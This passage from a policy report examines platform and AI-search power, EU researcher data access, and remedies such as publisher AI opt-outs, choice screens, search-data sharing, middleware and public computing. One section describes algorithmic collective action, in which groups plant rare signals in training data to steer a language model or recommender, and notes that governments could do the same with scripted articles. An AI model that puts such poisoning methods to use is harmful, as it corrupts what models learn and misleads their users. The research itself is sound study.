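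| HHI of attention shares | Attention shares of all sources | One large organisation among many small ones | Hide common ownership |
| Push and pull | The platform's estimates of value to users and advocates | Harm from content that people choose | Treat every click as a sign of value |
| Performative power | Experiments that change the algorithm | Slow effects and changes nobody tested | Test only mild changes |
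| Empowerment | A model of actions and their results | Whether the options are worth having | Add trivial options |
| Share of computing capacity | Ownership and rental of chips | What the owner does with the chips | Rent chips instead of owning them |

Attention share is probably the best starting point for assessing a proposed merger of news companies, since regulators can calculate it from a survey and see which audiences overlap. In Prat's 2012 data, a merger of the American networks ABC and CBS would have created a company with a power of 0.106, below Time Warner's. Performative power is more useful for a dispute about a ranking algorithm. Several measures rising together are better evidence of growing power than a jump in one, provided they don't all depend on the same survey.

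### Researchers' access to platform data

Surveys and browser extensions can supply some of these data, but platforms hold the rest. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk on the subject by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

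Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that are already public, such as posts anyone can read, though platforms disagree about what counts as public. Researchers apply directly to the platform. According to guidance from the European Commission (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections and fundamental rights.

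Paragraph 4 covers data that are not public, which could be far more useful for measuring power. For example, researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own experiments with new features, which they could use to estimate performative power without running their own experiments. But applicants must belong to an academic institution and get approval from a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision, and for most large platforms that country is Ireland.

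This route opened in October 2025 and has been slow to produce results. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. Bruns's summary indicates that the coordinators had not approved any application by mid-September.

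DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a research team filed on the day the application website opened. The Irish coordinator rejected it in February because it failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Two team members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so inexperience alone does not explain the failure. Strict checks are useful because the data could reveal people's private lives. Platforms made this argument when they resisted the rules, although Weller pointed out that they also sell such data.

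Researchers also have to work out what data to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data. The EU regulation does not require these to be exhaustive, but it lets researchers request data that the catalogues leave out. Weller called the existing catalogues superficial and said that outsiders understand the internal data of search engines even less well than that of social media.

Each application under Article 40 covers one platform, which is enough to study how that platform's ranking affects its users. Measuring attention share requires data on the same person's use of every source, including television and newspapers, and no platform has that data. Researchers will therefore still need surveys, or volunteers who share records from all their devices. The law also gives no access to data from services below the size threshold, or for research on risks that are not systemic.

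The European Commission can punish platforms that refuse to cooperate, and has fined X over access to public data. Researchers outside the EU may have less support in getting data. In the United Kingdom, an expert group found "significant barriers" to obtaining the data needed for research on online harms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

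The law began to cover AI assistants on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users and now falls under the data-access rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. Researchers who can connect their question to a systemic risk could now ask how often ChatGPT's search answers draw on each news outlet. They would need that information to calculate attention shares for the outlets as well as for the assistant.

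## Proposals to spread informational power more evenly

In 2026, British, Turkish and EU authorities took steps to reduce Google's control over search and AI answers, without waiting for better measurements. Researchers have proposed other remedies that nobody has yet tried on a large scale.

| Proposal | Who would act | What it would interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Let publishers leave AI answers but stay in search | Competition authorities | Google's use of its position in search to get material for AI answers |
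| Choice screens and new defaults | Competition authorities and courts | People's habit of staying with a search engine they never compared with others |
| Sharing search data | Competition authorities and courts | The cycle in which use yields data that improves the service |
| Letting users pick a ranking provider | Platforms, or legislators who compel them | The platform's sole control of ranking |
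| Data bargaining and coordinated action | Users, workers and publishers | The company's free use of other people's data |
| Public computing capacity | Governments | The cycle in which revenue buys chips |

### Leaving AI answers without leaving search

A publisher that wants readers from Google has to let Google's crawler, a program that collects web pages, copy its site. Google also uses these copies for its AI answers. Until 2026, a publisher could keep a page out of AI Overviews only in ways that also made it less visible in ordinary search results.

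In June, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued Google with the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which lets publishers withhold their pages from the training of AI models and from grounding, in which an AI system looks up pages while writing an answer. Google may not retaliate by changing how it ranks or displays a publisher's ordinary search results. It must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI answers and how often people click on them, and take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately.

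Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that the main duties took effect on 3 December and run until October 2030. However, the order does not require Google to remove what a model has already learned, and Google may still use a withheld article that appears in an open-source dataset.

Google objected that controls for single pages would force it to crawl sites constantly and would make its service inconsistent. It also argued that publishers who allowed grounding but refused training would be free-riding, because AI products can't exist without training. The CMA saw no evidence that page controls would require more crawling, and Google later accepted that it could introduce them within nine months. Some publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see what each collected. The CMA judged this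 about as effective as better controls but more expensive.

A publisher that withdraws from AI answers on its own may gain very little. Suppose ten newspapers report the same announcement and one withdraws. Google can write the same overview from the other nine and still show it above the tenth paper's link. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks to outside sites rose because the whole overview disappeared. A single newspaper can't make the overview disappear unless Google depends on its reporting, so a paper with an exclusive investigation has more bargaining power than one that covers the same events as everyone else.

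So far, publishers have been cautious. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, reports that Google began offering its new control worldwide at the end of August. But in November the head of one British media company said that "everyone is holding off", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*. A single switch covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and publishers did not know how many visitors they would lose by using it. The order gave Google until 3 December to supply British publishers with click data. Southern (2026), in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*, reported that Google had nothing to announce a month before the deadline.

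Google can also put publishers who opt out at a disadvantage without breaking the rule on ranking. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, reports that Google has begun to put its Top Stories, a row of prominent news links, inside AI Overviews. Google has also reportedly threatened to keep publishers out of its pilot AI deals if they opt out, according to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. The CMA acknowledges that publishers may feel unable to opt out, and says it will bring forward work on fair payment if necessary.

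Turkey's Competition Board went further on payment, though only for news publishers. Its interim order of 8 October requires Google to reflect the economic value of publishers' content, treat them without discrimination, and let them refuse AI use without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. The announcement gives no deadline or technical method (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). The Board is still investigating whether the AI features break competition law, including by excluding rival chatbots.

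The European Commission has an open case on the same subject. It sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out control, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In the United States, federal judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to order an opt-out in the government's search case against Google because he had too little evidence to support one. Agarwal and Sen have since measured how AI overviews affect traffic, but nobody has measured what happens when some publishers withdraw and others stay.

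That gap matters for the main objection, that withdrawals could make AI answers worse. The International Center for Law & Economics raises this possibility and adds that the British order binds only one company, while other AI developers are subject only to general law. The loss of quality would depend on who withdraws. Newspapers that spend heavily on reporting have the most reason to leave, while a government has a strong reason to stay if it wants AI systems to repeat its propaganda.

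### Defaults and choice screens

Allcott and colleagues paid people to try Bing in an experiment, then used the results to simulate how different rules would affect US desktop search.

| Simulated policy | Change in market share | Effect on the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people first install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Small benefit |
| Bing as the default on all browsers | Bing gains 39 points | Loss worth $73 |
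| Bing as the default at first, choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |
| Bing gets Google's search results and click data | Hardly any | Hardly any |

A choice screen does little because it leaves people's opinion of Bing unchanged.

Making Bing the default would give it about half of the market, but users would bear most of the harm. The median Chrome user in the model would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, or about $83 over a year. Some people would dislike the change much more but keep using Bing because they never reconsider their search engine.

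With a delayed choice screen, people use Bing for a while and then have to choose between keeping it and returning to Google. This is the most promising result in the table, but no government has tested it. The model covers only desktop computers and two search engines, and it leaves out possible benefits of competition such as cheaper advertising and more investment. A regulator would also have to decide which company gets the valuable first turn as the default.

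Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed a weaker version. Its revised plan, published in September, would add a choice screen to Android phones and Chrome listing up to 12 search services. Rijo reports that users could not skip the screen, could try a rival for at least a week before committing, and would get a reminder once a year. The plan includes a trial because offering a choice alone has done little elsewhere. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes the measure, says earlier choice screens for browsers and Android had modest, short-lived effects.

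Unlike the simulated policy, the trial in the British plan would be voluntary. More people might agree to a week's trial than to a lasting change, but a screen that offers the trial without any reward could easily produce a result closer to the 1.3-point one than to the 15-point one.

KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, argued in March that the CMA's proposals as a whole would do little to open up distribution to Google's competitors. In the United States, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to be the default search engine but let it keep paying to be the default. A rival can bid for the same position, but it would have to outbid a company that earns far more from each search.

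Choosing a default AI assistant matters less if rivals cannot use the same phone functions. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) requires Google to let people start a rival assistant by voice and have it act in other apps, for example to book a taxi. Users should see these changes from July 2027. They remove a disadvantage that a choice screen cannot, because an assistant that can't carry out requests will lose users even if they chose it themselves.

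### Sharing search data

If a market leader's data helps it stay ahead, sharing that data should help its competitors catch up. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data with other search engines, but Google's first attempt to comply was of little use to them.

*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dataset of search queries that Google opened in March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Google released the data quarterly, so they were four and a half months old on average. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the 30-user filter removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, and hardly any competitor used the data.

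In July 2026, the Commission therefore specified in detail what search data Google must share. From January 2027, competitors can get data on queries, rankings, views and clicks, with a delay that may be as short as seven days. AI chatbots that search the web also qualify. The price covers Google's extra costs and a reasonable return, with a further margin only in exceptional cases. Recipients may use the data for up to five years to improve their search services, but they may not use it to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

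Google's main objection is privacy. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the rules would expose Europeans' private searches to "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation, according to the Associated Press's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals by 2027* (2026). The Commission's method removes names, exact times and queries with rare terms such as passwords or street addresses. It also places each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Independent auditors must check every recipient before it gets the data and at least once a year afterwards.

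These safeguards reduce the risk, but they also remove some of the most useful data. A competitor can learn for itself which page people want when they search for the weather. It would learn far more from data on unusual queries, but these are also more likely to reveal who typed them.

The data might do little to change the market even if privacy were no problem. In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, the data improves Bing's results only slightly, and better results seem to win few users, so the effect on market share is very small.

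Search engines smaller than Bing could gain more from Google's data. If click-through rate rises by about half a percentage point with each doubling of data, Bing's gain of 1.3 points corresponds to roughly six times as much data. By the same rule, a search engine with a hundredth of Google's data would gain about 3.3 points, though a rule based on Bing may not hold for a much smaller company. The smallest companies would not get the data, because recipients need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU.

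The simulation also provides little evidence about AI chatbots, which could use the data to decide which pages to read before answering. The European Commission wants to include chatbots in the data sharing so that Google's advantage in search does not carry over to AI. The first test outside a simulation will come when competitors start using the data in 2027.

In the United States, Judge Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, but not its advertising data. Google appealed in January 2026. Access to the index could help a small competitor in a way the simulation did not test, because building an index has a large fixed cost unrelated to clicks.

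### Choosing a separate ranking provider

Middleware would let people stay on a platform but have someone else choose what they see there, whereas the remedies for search mostly help people move to another company. In *How to Save Democracy from Technology* (2021), Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel propose that outside companies or organisations rank and filter posts according to each user's wishes. For example, a user could keep their friends on Facebook and let a newspaper, university or church rank the posts in their feed.

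Letting users choose who ranks their feeds would reduce a platform's performative power in two ways. Suppose a platform's ranking could change users' viewing time by an average of 15 minutes a day. If a fifth of its users chose other providers, and the platform could no longer affect what they saw, its power would fall to 12 minutes. The remaining users would also be less captive, because they could switch to another provider without leaving their friends behind.

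The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds and moderation labels that other users have built, which shows that middleware is technically possible. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that outsiders can rerank the feeds of large platforms, but its participants did not choose their rankings. Nobody has yet run a large experiment that compares people who can choose a provider with people who cannot.

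Experience with defaults suggests that many users would never choose a middleware provider. Those who did might pick one that shows them only what they already agree with, so middleware could divide power among more organisations without exposing people to more views.

Privacy and cost are the main practical problems. Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, explains in *Making Middleware Work* (2021) that a middleware provider may need to see posts that a user's friends shared privately, without those friends' consent. Each provider would also have to judge huge amounts of material in many languages. AI models have since made that work cheaper, but a provider that rents a model from Google or OpenAI would give another large company a role in the feed.

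Middleware is less suited to AI assistants than to feeds. Someone else can reorder the separate posts in a feed, whereas an assistant selects facts and writes about them in one process. An outside organisation could supply the assistant's sources or standing instructions, but the company's model would still determine how they were used.

### Bargaining over data and coordinated action

A single user has almost no bargaining power over data, because losing one person's records barely affects a company. Users might have more power if they acted together. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated what would happen to a recommendation system if groups of users withheld or deleted their data. They concluded that such strikes could be effective, but that organisers would face significant trade-offs.

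Evidence from Bing suggests that a data strike against a large search engine would have to be enormous to do much harm, since losing half its data would lower its click-through rate by only about half a point. Data sharing and data strikes are both weak because the leader has more data than it needs for many common queries. Strikers could do more damage by withholding rare data, such as expert answers or records in a language with few speakers.

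Publishers have bargained as a group more than users have, and some governments have helped them. A Canadian law passed in 2023 required large platforms to pay for news. Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta decided it could manage without news and removed it from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Collective bargaining therefore works only if the company needs what the group can withhold.

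People can also change a system by altering their data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a group that adds an unusual signal to its data so that a model learns to connect the signal with a certain result. If the model fits its training data as well as possible, the group's success rate is at least

S ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. S is the chance that someone who uses the signal later gets the result the group wants.

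Suppose a group's members contribute 1% of the data, and the signal appears in 0.1% of the rest. The group's records with the signal outnumber everyone else's by about ten to one, and the formula guarantees success at least 90% of the time. If the signal appears in 1% of other people's data, the formula guarantees almost nothing. A small group therefore needs a rare signal more than it needs extra members.

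The researchers tested the idea on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform. The group's members inserted an unusual character into their résumés to make a language model associate the character with a certain skill. Over more than 2,000 training runs, even very small groups gained considerable control over the model's predictions.

Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2024) got a similar result in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, where simulated fans promoted a little-known artist by adding a song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in the data, with little loss to other songs.

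Both experiments used real data and models, but neither involved a real campaign. In a real one, members would have to find one another, agree on a goal and keep cooperating, and the company could filter out the signal once it noticed. More seriously, the method works for anyone who can coordinate. A government that publishes thousands of scripted articles is also a small group changing what a model learns, and it can organise its staff far more easily than fans or freelancers can organise themselves.

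### Public computing capacity

Governments can buy chips and let researchers, small companies and public bodies use them. This would give people without much money some access to the kind of computing capacity that a few companies now own, though existing programmes are tiny compared with what those companies have.

| Programme | Size | Share of world AI computing at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
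| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | About 0.03% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips | About 0.05% |
| IndiaAI Mission, India | More than 38,000 chips in 2025 | About 0.2% |
| AI gigafactories, European Union (planned) | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | About 2.5% |

The shares are rough because they count every chip as one Nvidia H100 and compare the total with the 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 900 times the computing capacity of Isambard-AI. India's programme mainly subsidises the use of chips that private companies own, so it spreads access more than ownership.

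The European plan is large enough to matter, but its share of world computing capacity will shrink before the sites open. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach about 218 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. Five sites with 100,000 chips each would then hold just over 1% of it, even if each chip were equivalent to five H100s.

In the United States, a federal task force recommended in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. That is about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing capacity and services that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies had donated. Researchers who want to study these companies' power would therefore rely partly on the companies' donations.

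Public computing can still be useful at this size. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on the Alps supercomputer. They published its parameters, training methods and details of its data, so outsiders can examine it much more thoroughly than a commercial model. Apertus does not match the leading commercial models, but it may be good enough for a school or a public office.

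The strongest objection to public computing is that the money might do more good elsewhere. Like a company, a government has to keep buying chips to maintain its share of computing power, and it buys them mostly from Nvidia, which strengthens another powerful company. Public computing is easier to justify for work that companies have little reason to do, such as testing whether models favour their owners, than as a way to catch up with the largest laboratories.

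### Privacy, quality, state control and new gatekeepers

Sharing data with more companies also raises the risk of a leak. If each of 20 recipients had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Audits can lower the risk for each recipient, but every new recipient adds to the total. This risk is a reason to share only data that would really help competitors, and the weak effects in the search simulation make large-scale sharing harder to justify.

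Lower quality also harms users, but the company facing a remedy has both the best data on quality and a reason to exaggerate the harm. Regulators could require it to release the results of randomised tests from before and after a change. Without those results, they have to choose between the company's warnings and its rivals' optimistic predictions.

Remedies can also give governments influence over what people read. The British rule that Google may not penalise publishers for opting out gives officials little room to favour anyone. Turkey's requirement that Google's terms reflect the value of news is more open to abuse, because someone has to decide what each publisher's work is worth. A government could use that decision to reward friendly newspapers, much as Hungary's government used state advertising. Ministers could show the same favouritism if they choose who may use public computers.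 Published criteria and independent courts reduce this danger, so a remedy that is fairly safe in one country may be dangerous in a country that lacks them.

Even a successful remedy may leave two gatekeepers in place of one. In the model by Allcott and colleagues, a delayed choice screen would reduce Google's share of searches from 89% to 74% and raise Bing's from 11% to 26%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, would fall from about 8,000 to 6,150, so the market would still be highly concentrated. Microsoft, which owns Bing and a large share of the world's AI computing capacity, would gain the most.

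Britain's choice screen could have a similar effect if it lists AI assistants. The News Media Association, which represents British publishers, warns that this could send people to assistants that refer very few readers to publishers and are not bound by the rules imposed on Google. Its members have an interest in keeping their referral traffic, as OpenAI does in appearing on the screen. Leaving assistants off would protect publishers in the short run, but it would also protect Google from the competitors that seem most able to take its users. The CMA could instead list only assistants that give publishers the same controls Google has to offer.
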